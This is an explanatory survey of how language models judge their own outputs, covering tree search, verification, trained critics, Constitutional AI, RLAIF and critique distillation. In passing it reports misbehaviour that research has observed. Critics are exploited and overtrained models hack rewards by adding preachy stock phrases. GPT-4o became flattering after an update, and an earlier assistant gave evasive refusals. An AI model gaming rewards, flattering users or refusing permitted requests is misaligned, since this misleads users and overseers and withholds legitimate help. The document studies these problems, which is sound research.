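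In the tree search, each equation is a thought. GPT-4 proposes equations and rates three times whether the remaining numbers can reach 24. To do this, it can try a few quick combinations or notice, for example, that 1, 2 and 3 are too small. The program keeps the five best candidates at each level and never backtracks in this task. Yao and colleagues tested the method on 100 relatively hard games.

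| Method (GPT-4) | Games solved | Generated tokens per game | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% | | |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% | | |
| Most common of 100 chains | 9.0% | | |
| Up to 10 rounds of revision, told when wrong | 27% | | |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% | 1,800 | $0.13 |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% | 6,700 | $0.47 |
| Tree, keeping 1 candidate | 45% | | |
| Tree, keeping 5 candidates | 74% | 5,500 | $0.74 |

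The "best of 100" rows count a game as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes an oracle that picks out the right one. That is reasonable here because a short program can check the arithmetic, but most tasks offer no such check. The tree still solved about 50% more games than the 100 chains, with fewer generated tokens. Yao and colleagues also list fewer prompt tokens for the tree, so its higher dollar cost is odd. By their cost figures, each solved game cost about $1.00 with the tree and $0.96 with the 100 chains.

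In this game, the model's skill at proposing steps mattered more than its skill at judging them. GPT-4 succeeded 74% of the time when it judged its own proposals and 64% when GPT-3.5 judged them, so a cheaper outside judge preserved most of the success rate. When GPT-3.5 proposed the steps, the success rate was 31% with GPT-4 as judge and 19% with GPT-3.5 as judge. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) likewise reports that larger models excel at generating thoughts, not at telling good ones from bad.

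The search used backtracking on mini crosswords, which have five words across and five down. After each new word, GPT-4 judged whether every remaining clue could still fit the letters in place. If any clue seemed impossible, the program abandoned that branch and backtracked. The search got 60% of words right and completed 4 of 20 puzzles, while chain of thought got 15.6% of words right. Without backtracking, the search got 20% of words right.

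GPT-4 also rejected some correct words, such as "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", which it took for a misspelling of "agenda". Pruning on the model's judgement still helped overall, since the share of correct words fell to 41.5% when Yao and colleagues turned it off. But without pruning, the search found full solutions to four puzzles, three of which it had failed to solve with pruning on. It submitted only one of the four because its rule for choosing the final output missed the others.

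On a creative writing task, GPT-4 drew up five plans, voted for one, wrote five passages from it and voted again. GPT-4 rated the resulting passages 7.56 out of 10 for coherence on average, compared with 6.93 for passages written from a single plan. Human readers preferred the tree search passage in 41 comparisons and the single-plan passage in 21, with 38 ties. Repeatedly revising one direct draft did about as well, at 7.67. When a draft can be revised, searching over alternatives may have little advantage over the revision loop in Self-Refine.

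### Self-evaluation in Monte Carlo tree search

The breadth-first version discards a branch for good after one round of ratings. Monte Carlo tree search, which is also used in programs that play Go, updates its estimate of each branch as it explores the steps that follow. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses this search in a method called RAP. The same language model proposes actions, predicts the state each action leads to, and supplies much of the reward.

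Each round starts at the root and moves down the tree. At state $s$, the program selects the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\left[\,Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(c(s,a))}}\,\right]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the estimated future reward of action $a$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, and $N(c(s,a))$ is the number of visits to the child the action leads to. The second term favours branches the search has rarely tried, and $w$ sets its weight. Suppose that after ten visits to a state, one child has $Q = 0.7$ and seven visits, and another has $Q = 0.5$ and three visits. With $w = 1$, their totals are 1.27 and 1.38, so the search chooses the lower-rated child. With $w = 0.5$, it chooses the higher-rated one.

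At a leaf of the tree, the model proposes new actions and simulates one sequence of actions to its end. The program then passes the rewards back up the path and updates each $Q$. These rewards can come from the model's evaluation of its own steps. RAP can ask the model "Is this reasoning step correct?" and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward for the step. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) notes that this evaluation uses only the current state and action, not the whole reasoning trace, which limits the compute it needs.

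RAP relies on self-evaluation more for some tasks than for others. For logic puzzles from PrOntoQA, self-evaluation is the whole reward. With LLaMA-33B, RAP found complete correct proofs for 78.8% of them, against 64.8% for chain of thought. For GSM8K, Hao and colleagues combine the model's rating of how helpful a sub-question is with the agreement among several sampled answers to it. In Blocksworld, where the task is to stack blocks in a given order, they use the action's probability and a count of the goal conditions met. RAP's large gains over chain of thought in Blocksworld are therefore evidence that search helps, but not that self-criticism does.

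On GSM8K, ten rounds of RAP solved 48.6% of problems, slightly more than the 46.8% solved by a majority vote over ten independent chains. RAP reached 51.6% when it also combined the answers from its rounds, so part of its modest advantage over majority voting came from pooling answers.

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, replaced the simulated world with a real environment. Their method, LATS, uses the same selection rule with a value $V(s)$ in place of $Q$. When the agent takes an action, such as a Wikipedia search, it sees the result before the model scores the new state. The initial value is

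$$V(s) = \lambda\,\mathrm{LM}(s) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{SC}(s)$$

where $\mathrm{LM}(s)$ is the model's own score and $\mathrm{SC}(s)$ is higher for actions that it samples repeatedly. At the end of an attempt, the environment returns a reward $r$, and each value on the path becomes a running average that includes it. After a failure, the model also writes a reflection for later attempts, as in Reflexion.

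On 100 HotpotQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.63 with LATS. Without the model's scores for branches, it reached only 0.37, about the same as taking the best of 50 ordinary attempts (0.38). Every method received feedback on whether a finished answer was correct, so the experiment showed that the model's scores helped decide where to search next, but didn't test whether they could identify the right answer. The search also used many tokens, averaging about 173,000 per successful run. LATS works only where the agent can return to an earlier state, which it can't do after sending an email or placing an order.

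### Judging whole answers instead

A simpler approach is best-of-n sampling, in which the model judges its own complete answers. It wastes computation on answers that went wrong in the first line, but the model can evaluate the entire argument instead of predicting how an unfinished one will turn out. Wrongly rejecting a correct answer also does less damage, since the model may produce that answer again in another sample, whereas pruning a branch removes everything below it.

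*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) tested this with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model gave 200 answers to each question and checked every answer repeatedly. Each answer's score was the average of its checks. When several answers scored within 0.05 of the top score, the model compared them in pairs. The results come from single runs.

| Benchmark | One answer | Most common of 200 | Self-verified choice from 200 | o1-preview, one answer |
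|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| MATH | 426 of 500 | 460 of 500 | 467 of 500 | 428 of 500 |
| LiveBench Math | 104 of 200 | 118 of 200 | 135 of 200 | 131 of 200 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 63 of 140 | 75 of 140 | 97 of 140 | 95 of 140 |

One AIME problem shows how verification can outperform a majority vote. Of the 200 answers, 124 were 1, which is wrong, and only one was 601, the correct answer. The model gave the correct solution an average score of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the highest-scoring wrong answer and 0.36 for the most common one. A majority vote can't recover such a rare answer, and using the vote as a training reward, as in TTRL, can reinforce a common mistake.

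Zhao and colleagues also found that selection improved as the pool grew, even on questions for which the pool already contained a right answer. They think this is because a larger pool is more likely to include a right answer with a clean, complete argument, which is easier to verify. Comparing answers also helped, because errors can be found by looking where two solutions disagree. Rewriting a loose chain of thought as a structured proof before checking it helped too.

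Generating 200 answers and checking each one 50 times takes 10,200 model calls per question, before any tie-break. Using those calls for extra votes wouldn't have worked better on AIME, where a majority vote over 10,000 answers was no more accurate than one over 50.

The comparison with o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI trained to reason at length, is much less even. Gemini needed thousands of calls to score slightly higher than a single response from o1-preview, so the table gives little evidence about which approach uses computation better. It also doesn't show whether o1-preview would have gained from the same search. Lu and colleagues found that reasoning models gain little from judging their finished answers, which is some reason to doubt it, but they didn't test tree search or 50 checks per answer. A better test would compare one long attempt with explicit search when a reasoning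 model uses the same number of tokens for each. The Game of 24 experiment roughly matched generated tokens, but it used the GPT-4 of May 2023, which is a poor guide to models that already explore and backtrack within their own reasoning.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect judge

A simple calculation gives a limit on what selection can achieve. Suppose the policy is right with probability $p$, and the judge accepts a share $a$ of right answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones. The system samples until the judge accepts an answer and returns that one. Its chance of being right is

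$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

If the policy is right 40% of the time and the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, then out of 100 answers the judge accepts 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of accepted answers are right. Sampling more answers makes it more likely that the judge accepts at least one, with a 99.9% chance after ten attempts, but an accepted answer is still only 64% likely to be right. If the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the policy and accepts 70% of its wrong answers, it accepts 42 wrong ones alongside the 32 right ones. Accuracy is then 43%, three points higher than without a judge.

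The calculation assumes that every question is equally hard, that attempts are independent, and that the judge's error rates stay fixed. Repeated checks can exceed the limit if their errors are independent. Requiring two independent acceptances would raise the 64% to 83%. The second check adds nothing if the model misreads the answer the same way each time.

The result is worse when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose the policy is right 75% of the time on half the questions and 5% of the time on the other half, which still averages 40%. After one attempt at each question, 64% of the accepted answers are right, as before. But the judge has rejected the answers to many of the hard questions, and if the system keeps sampling, it eventually accepts an answer to those too, usually a wrong one. Once every question has an accepted answer, accuracy is 89% on the easy half and 12% on the hard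 half, or about 51% overall.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in code. They let models resample programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary unit tests, then checked that program with a much fuller set. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. For some of these models, passing programs were right less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so even unlimited resampling couldn't have closed the gap.

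More attempts could also do harm. Stroebl and colleagues gave a right program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for a wrong one that passed, and counted no answer as 0. Even ignoring the cost of computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. By the same reasoning, if 64% of the answers accepted by the hypothetical judge above are right, returning them does more harm than good when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.8 times the value of a right one. At 43%, the limit is about 0.8 times.

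These verifiers were tests that people had written, so the measured rates don't carry over to models that judge themselves. But the limit applies to any judge with fixed error rates. Zhao and colleagues' system avoids it in part because it ranks answers by score instead of taking the first acceptable one, and because right answers were easier to recognise in a larger pool. A formal proof checker avoids it by never accepting a wrong proof. No such checker exists for proofs in ordinary language, so DeepSeekMath-V2's developers trained a proof writer to check proofs as well.

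### Trained critics in search

Training a critic can lower its error rate, but more search is also more likely to exploit the errors that remain, which is a form of reward hacking. Nebius' *Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents* (2025) describes this problem in critics that read an agent's work and output one number, the predicted chance of success. The selected attempt could get worse as the pool of attempts grew, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a bad attempt that the critic overrated. When the critic guided individual steps, its predictions rose during runs that ended in failure.

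The Nebius researchers then tried a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model prompted to be strict still accepted too many failed attempts. Reinforcement learning with known outcomes also went wrong at first, because failures outnumbered successes in the data and the critic learned to reject everything. After balancing the data, the researchers penalised wrong acceptances. Their strictest scheme gave a reward of 0.5 for rightly accepting an attempt, 1 for rightly rejecting one, −1 for wrongly accepting and 0 for wrongly rejecting. Under this scheme, accepting has the higher expected reward only if the critic is more than 80% sure the attempt succeeded, compared with 50% under the balanced scheme.

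Stricter critics didn't always choose better. The lenient prompted critic did about as well as a strict trained one at selecting one of ten attempts at each of 50 programming tasks. It sometimes identified a successful attempt when the strict critic rejected all ten. The trained critics were more useful with unfamiliar agents and tools. The prompted critic did no better than random selection with the more capable of two unfamiliar agents. Nebius also found cases that no critic could have judged by reading alone, because the agent hadn't run the tests that would have shown whether its fix worked.

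In *Can We Further Elicit Reasoning in LLMs?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison between trained critics and self-evaluation. In their system, CR-Planner, GPT-4o writes reasoning steps and search queries, and critics with 8 billion parameters decide what to do next and which of three candidates to keep. To train the critics, they ran Monte Carlo tree search on problems with known answers and recorded which steps led to better outcomes. On 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, CR-Planner raised GPT-4o's success rate from 10.10% to 17.59%. GPT-4o also improved when it acted as its own critic, but by less than with the trained critics.

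Part of the gain came from retrieving textbook passages and similar problems, since the rate was 14.33% without retrieval. The critics had learned from GPT-4o's attempts and helped other models less, adding 4.56 points with Claude 3.5 and 2.61 with Llama 3.1. Li and colleagues think the critics were too specific to GPT-4o.

Search can improve a critique as well as an answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT to find faults in code that ChatGPT wrote. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and ranked critiques of it, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. The researchers used the reward model first to train CriticGPT and then to guide a search over its critiques.

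The search forces CriticGPT to begin a comment by quoting part of the code. It samples four continuations, keeps the two with the highest reward, and forces each to add another comment. Four rounds produce 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques, from which the program picks the one with the highest

$$\text{reward model score} + m \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

A larger $m$ favours longer critiques. If one critique scores 2.0 with two quoted passages and another scores 1.4 with five, the shorter one ranks higher at $m = 0.1$ and the longer one at $m = 0.3$. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also included more trivial complaints and more invented bugs. The researchers could adjust this balance in the search without retraining the critic.

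CriticGPT isn't strictly a self-critic, because its search uses a separate reward model as the judge. When McAleese and colleagues used the same search and reward model with ordinary ChatGPT, the critiques became more thorough but stayed less precise than CriticGPT's. At a given level of thoroughness, contractors working with CriticGPT made fewer false claims than the search alone. The best balance between thoroughness and precision for training the next model remained unknown, because testing each setting would have required a separate round of data collection and training.

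## Constitutional AI: critiques and AI preferences become training data

Revision and search use extra computation on every question and leave the model's weights unchanged. Constitutional AI instead turns the model's judgements into training data, so that the trained model gives the better answer on its first attempt. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, developed the method at Anthropic to make a helpful assistant harmless. People wrote a short list of principles, the constitution, but did not label which answers were harmful. One motive was speed, since changing the objective means editing a few sentences rather than collecting new human labels.

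### First stage: critique, revise, imitate

The process starts with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, using human feedback, so it also helps with harmful requests. When Bai and colleagues asked a 52-billion-parameter version how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it advised going at a busy time and taking small items such as candy and batteries.

They then added an instruction to criticise that answer, followed by an instruction to rewrite it. Each pair of instructions counts as one principle. There are 16 of them, and the program draws one at random for each of four rounds. The theft answer changed as follows:

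1. The first critique objected that the answer gave practical advice on committing a crime. The rewrite advised against stealing and suggested food banks and assistance programmes.
2. The second critique called the new answer perfect, and the rewrite barely changed it.
3. The third critique complained that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which it already did. The rewrite added a plea not to commit a crime.
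4. The fourth critique worried that talk of the law was too intense for young children, probably because the program had drawn a principle about suitability for children. The rewrite left the law out.

The first rewrite removed most of the harmful content, which Bai and colleagues found to be typical. They collected rewrites for 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts, and a language model generated the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the prompts and the rewrites from all four rounds, without the drafts or critiques. To preserve helpfulness, they also trained it on the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary requests. They call the resulting model SL-CAI.

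This stage also prepares the model for reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce answers the policy sometimes gives. After fine-tuning, the policy already gives some acceptable answers to harmful prompts.

### Second stage: a model picks the better answer

The second stage follows the standard method of learning from human feedback, except that a model compares the answers for harmlessness. SL-CAI writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A "feedback model" then receives the conversation, a principle drawn from a second list of 16, and the two answers as options A and B. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers take the feedback model's probabilities for A and B and rescale them to sum to one.

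Suppose SL-CAI answers the theft question once by suggesting food banks and once with a harsh lecture about prison. If the feedback model gives A a probability of 0.24 and B a probability of 0.06, the label is 0.8 for A. A preference model, which is a learned reward model, then trains on this label. With $q$ for the label and $\Delta = r(A) - r(B)$ for the difference in scores, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

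$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,q \log \sigma(\Delta) + (1-q)\log \sigma(-\Delta)\,\big]$$

The loss is lowest at $\Delta = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is 1.39 here. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the preference model scores the policy's new answers to the theft question.

In a variant, the feedback model writes out its reasoning before it chooses. This pushed nearly all of its labels close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better results when they restricted the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. In the formula, a label of 0.99 corresponds to a score difference of 4.6, and a label of 0.6 to only 0.41. At the optimum of the standard objective with $\beta = 0.1$, two answers that start out equally likely would end up at odds of about $10^{20}$ to 1 with a label of 0.99 and 58 to 1 with a label of 0.6. Restricting the labels is therefore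 a form of regularisation, because it limits how much one overconfident judgement can change the policy.

The policy from this variant answered the theft question by explaining that stealing harms store employees and other customers. It suggested assistance programmes, a job or help from loved ones, and ended by offering support. Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, had replied "I'm sorry. I won't respond".

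### What the feedback model replaced

Constitutional AI replaced only one part of the earlier training process:

| Part of the process | Earlier assistant | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is more helpful | people | people (135,296 comparisons) |
| Which answer is more harmless | people | feedback model (182,831 comparisons) |
| Score during reinforcement learning | learned preference model | learned preference model |

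People also wrote the principles and the worked examples in the prompts, and the initial helpful model had learned from human labels.

In the first stage, the same weights draft, criticise and rewrite each response, so the model is strictly its own critic. In the second stage, the critic is a different but closely related model. The policy starts as SL-CAI, while the feedback model is either a pretrained model or, when it writes out its reasoning, the original helpful model. A separate network trained to imitate the feedback model's choices provides the reward.

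### Results on helpfulness and harmlessness

Crowdworkers talked to pairs of models and chose the better reply at each turn, and Bai and colleagues converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. After the first stage, the model was more harmless than the purely helpful assistant but less harmless than the one trained on both kinds of human label. It was also less helpful than either. After reinforcement learning, it was the most harmless of all, with little loss of helpfulness. Written reasoning made it slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

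The comparison gave the new method an advantage, however, because Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Earlier crowdworkers had no such rule, and their labels probably rewarded evasive refusals. The assistant trained on those labels was therefore tested against a standard it had not been trained to meet. The result shows that a constitution can produce the behaviour its designers want, but not that AI labels are better than human labels collected under the same instructions.

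Bai and colleagues scored the rewrites with preference models trained on human labels. Harmlessness scores rose with each of the four rewrites, while helpfulness scores fell. The researchers advise caution about the later gains because the scores become less reliable at high values. The number of principles had no clear effect on harmlessness, though they expected a longer list to produce more varied answers, which would help exploration in the second stage.

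Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a rewrite without a critique. Small models did better with the critique, but it made almost no difference for large ones, and the 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In Self-Refine, by contrast, ChatGPT scored zero on sentiment reversal without feedback. This is probably because the rewrite instruction in Constitutional AI already names the harms to remove, so a capable model can act on it directly. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

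Too much reinforcement learning led to reward hacking. Overtrained models scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts. In the published samples, "I'm here to support you" closes answers about both shoplifting and domestic violence. Rewriting some principles to discourage preachy answers and drawing on many principles both seemed to help, but Bai and colleagues judged this by reading the outputs.

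### AI labels against human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared human and AI preferences more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, Bai and colleagues' name for their second stage. Lee and colleagues trained a small model, PaLM 2 XS, with a reward model based on either human preferences or those of the much larger PaLM 2 L. PaLM 2 L reasoned about each pair of responses and judged the pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two results to reduce its bias towards one position. Human evaluators then compared the trained policies with the starting model.

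| Human evaluation | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful reply preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Reply rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When evaluators compared the two trained policies directly, they had no significant preference on summaries or helpfulness. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and length accounted for more than half of the apparent gain on summaries. Adjusting for length affected the two policies about equally. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining the two kinds of labels brought no improvement over human labels alone.

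PaLM 2 L is much larger than the policy, so these gains could come simply from distilling a larger model into a smaller one. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the summary experiment with an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS as the labeller. Evaluators still preferred the trained policy's summaries 68% of the time, or 59% after adjusting for length.

This is a surprisingly good result for a weak judge. PaLM 2 XS agreed with human preferences on only 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 L. In 56% of pairs, the smaller model picked the same position after the answers were swapped, so it can't have been choosing on content in those cases. Averaging over both orders cancels some of this bias, and a reward model trained on many comparisons can average out random errors. The reward model trained on these labels agreed with people 66.4% of the time, which fits this explanation, although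 that figure and the judge's 62.7% come from different test sets.

### Dropping the reward model

Lee and colleagues then removed the separate reward model. In direct RLAIF, or d-RLAIF, a language model reads each new answer during training and rates it from 1 to 10. Instead of taking the single most likely rating, the method averages over the probabilities of all ten:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x)$$

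If the judge gives probabilities of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the score is 7.1. The training program rescales this score to between −1 and 1 and uses it as the reward. Because the score is continuous, two answers that would both get a 7 can receive different rewards.

With PaLM 2 XS as the judge, evaluators preferred the d-RLAIF summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time. They also preferred the d-RLAIF summaries in 60% of comparisons (56% after adjusting for length) with a policy trained through a reward model on the same labeller's preferences. Lee and colleagues suggest that the direct method did better because it loses no information in copying the judge's preferences into another network, and because it has no reward model to become outdated as the policy changes. However, the judge must run throughout training. With a separate reward model, the labeller runs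 only once beforehand, so developers can use a larger labeller.

For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint. The trained policy's replies won 66% of comparisons with the starting policy's. No stronger model supplied the reward, so this is better evidence of bootstrapping than the experiments with PaLM 2 L. The judge stayed frozen while the policy changed. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, each updated model instead labels the answers for the following round.

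### How a helpful model can train itself to be harmless

Bai and colleagues say that their first stage "bootstraps" the helpful model's ability to follow instructions. The model would advise a shoplifter, but it could still produce training data for harmlessness because it had learned from its training text that people regard theft as wrong, and it said so when prompted with a principle. Its ordinary answers ignored this because its later training had rewarded only helpfulness. Fine-tuning on the rewrites makes the model give harmless answers by default, rather than only on request.

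This kind of bootstrapping requires less of a model than self-improvement in mathematics does. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for consistency, bases self-improvement on the familiar premise that checking an answer is easier than producing one. A model can't solve a hard problem just because a prompt tells it to be correct. But for harmlessness, large models produced good rewrites even without a critique, so they could already generate the desired behaviour. The training needed only for the model to answer differently when the principle was in its prompt.

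In the second stage, the feedback model must also recognise the better of two answers. Bai and colleagues tested this on 438 pairs of replies, about half written to be difficult. Larger models were more accurate, and accuracy also rose when models wrote out their reasoning. The largest were nearly as accurate as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

### The inherited-values objection

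A critic can object that the feedback model teaches only values it already has and recognises. A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" doesn't define harm, so the model applies its own understanding of it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the training target as a compression of another model's approximation of human values. If that approximation omits something, the policy can't learn it from the labels.

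The kind of error in feedback matters as well as its frequency. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but largely unbiased, and AI feedback as biased but less noisy. Suppose two judges each mislabel a quarter of all comparisons. One makes mistakes at random across every topic, so most labels on each topic are still right and a reward model can learn the correct preference. The other is wrong only about medical advice, where it always prefers a reassuring answer to a safe one. A reward model trained on its labels learns to favor dangerous reassurance, and more labels from the same judge reinforce the error. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that repeated training cycles can strengthen such biases and make them harder to find.

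A related criticism is that AI feedback mainly passes on abilities the judge already has. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) examined pipelines that fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then used GPT-4 as the critic. Almost all the gain from reinforcement learning came from using a critic stronger than the model that supplied the fine-tuning answers, and fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone worked better. This finding weakens many claims for AI feedback in instruction following, but it doesn't explain the helpful-dialogue result of Lee and colleagues, where the judge was no stronger than the starting policy.

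The best reply to the main objection is that a model can recognise a value it doesn't hold. The helpful model didn't act on the principle against aiding crime, yet it could apply that principle to its own answer. Designers can therefore teach a standard that the judge doesn't follow by default, as long as the judge understands the wording. How much of the standard comes from the designers depends on how specific that wording is. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that fairly specific principles encode some of their designers' preferences, while "avoid harmfulness" hardly encodes any. Many of the principles in the 2022 constitution are closer to the vague kind.

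Larger models are also better at predicting what people prefer. On summaries, a middle-sized PaLM 2 labeller agreed with human choices 73.8% of the time, more often than PaLM 2 XS and less often than PaLM 2 L. But agreement on ordinary preferences gives little reassurance about harms that the judge has never learned to detect.

Human feedback is not neutral either. Crowdworkers' labels had taught Anthropic's earlier assistant to be evasive. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the company's written specification discourages flattery. OpenAI traced the problem partly to an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The written standard at least made it possible to identify the flattery as a fault. None of these replies helps where the constitution has a gap and the model has a blind spot, because finding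 such a gap requires a check from outside the loop.

### Written specifications in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a constitution, but in January 2026 it replaced the list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training. Claude writes documents and conversations about it, produces answers that fit it and ranks possible answers. All of this can serve as training data for later versions, in which case the judge is an earlier version of the model being trained. Anthropic expects explanations to generalise better than rules to new situations, but it kept firm rules for a few high-stakes cases, such as help with biological weapons.

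Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) provides some evidence for that expectation. Training on prompts close to a test for blackmail reduced blackmail in that test but didn't improve results on a separate alignment assessment. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably did improve alignment, even though these texts looked nothing like the tests. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough without an explanation of the reasons. This bears on the inherited-values objection because it suggests that developers can teach a model a standard before asking it to judge by that standard. In this case, people at Anthropic still had to decide what the standard should be.

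OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents it as a target for training and evaluation. One of the company's techniques is deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about the specification before answering. A judge model that can read the specification supplies a reward. OpenAI says such techniques help but aren't a complete solution, since a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. It also argues that more intelligent models will still need a specification, because intelligence doesn't settle which trade-offs between values to make.

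OpenAI's most detailed account of a model grading against its specification concerns evaluation. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested the company's models on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses. GPT-5 Thinking read the specification, the conversation and a short rubric for the case, then scored the answer from 1 to 7. It graded each answer five times, and an answer counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7.

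| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The model that also served as the grader scored highest. That could reflect better behaviour, a preference for its own way of answering, or both. Guo and Wolfe checked the grades against human labels, and when the two disagreed, they looked for an error in the rubric, the grader or the label. But they used hypothetical answers written for the check, so it provides little evidence about whether the grader favours its own real answers.

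The rubrics also bear on the inherited-values objection. In theory the grader needs only the specification, but Guo and Wolfe found that it was more accurate when given a short note on what compliance meant in each case. So even a capable model sometimes applies a written standard differently than the people who wrote it would. Rubrics are also used in training, as in Kimi K2, which combines self-judging with checkable tasks.

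Guo and Wolfe's prompts are mostly simple, everyday requests, without adversarial tricks or long agent tasks. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that OpenAI's documentation for its agent model GPT-5.3 Codex covers avoiding destructive actions on data, but doesn't clearly evaluate whether the model stays within its agreed scope or pauses to ask for approval.

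## SDPO: learning from the model's reading of its own mistakes

Constitutional AI trained its model on rewritten answers and discarded the critiques. Unlike the rewrites, the critiques record what was wrong with the first attempts, and later methods try to train on that information too. These methods are forms of distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce what a teacher produces. The student can learn to write the critique, to write the revision that follows from it, or to adopt the change the critique makes to each token's probability. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) does the last of these, and its teacher is the model itself with feedback in the prompt.

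### Writing critiques and using them

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained models to critique answers. Given a question $x$ and an answer $y$ that may be wrong, the model learns to write a critique $c$ by maximising $\log P(c \mid x, y)$. The 50,000 questions came from WebInstruct, a collection of educational web material in which more than half of the sampled answers contain errors. GPT-4o wrote the training critiques. At test time, the model answers the question directly.

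Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on critiques written by GPT-4o raised its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.8% to 57.1%. Training it to imitate GPT-4o's answers to the same questions raised the score to only 50.4%. The teacher was the same in both cases, so its strength can't explain the difference. Longer training texts don't explain it either, since short critiques still gave 55.2%. Wang and colleagues found mistakes in about a fifth of the 50 critiques they inspected. When the model criticised and refined its own answers, it did worse than when it answered directly. It overlooked real errors and objected to correct solutions.

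In Critique-Guided Distillation, the student uses critiques but never writes them. Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, let the student answer a question, then have a stronger teacher write a critique $c$ of that answer $y'$ and a corrected answer $\hat y$. The student $S$ minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log S(\hat y \mid x, y', c)$$

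and at test time it receives only the question. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama student and a 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher, the average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.3% to 46.9%. Critique Fine-Tuning with the same teacher gave 41.5%, and imitating the teacher's direct answers gave 43.7%.

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also tested whether the student learns from the content of the critique. They kept the student's answers and the corrected answers fixed and changed only the critique. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the student scored 31.7% after training with critiques of its actual errors, 26.7% when the same stock phrase replaced every critique, and 18.3% with critiques of unrelated problems. The order was the same on MATH-500, but the highest and lowest scores were only about two points apart.

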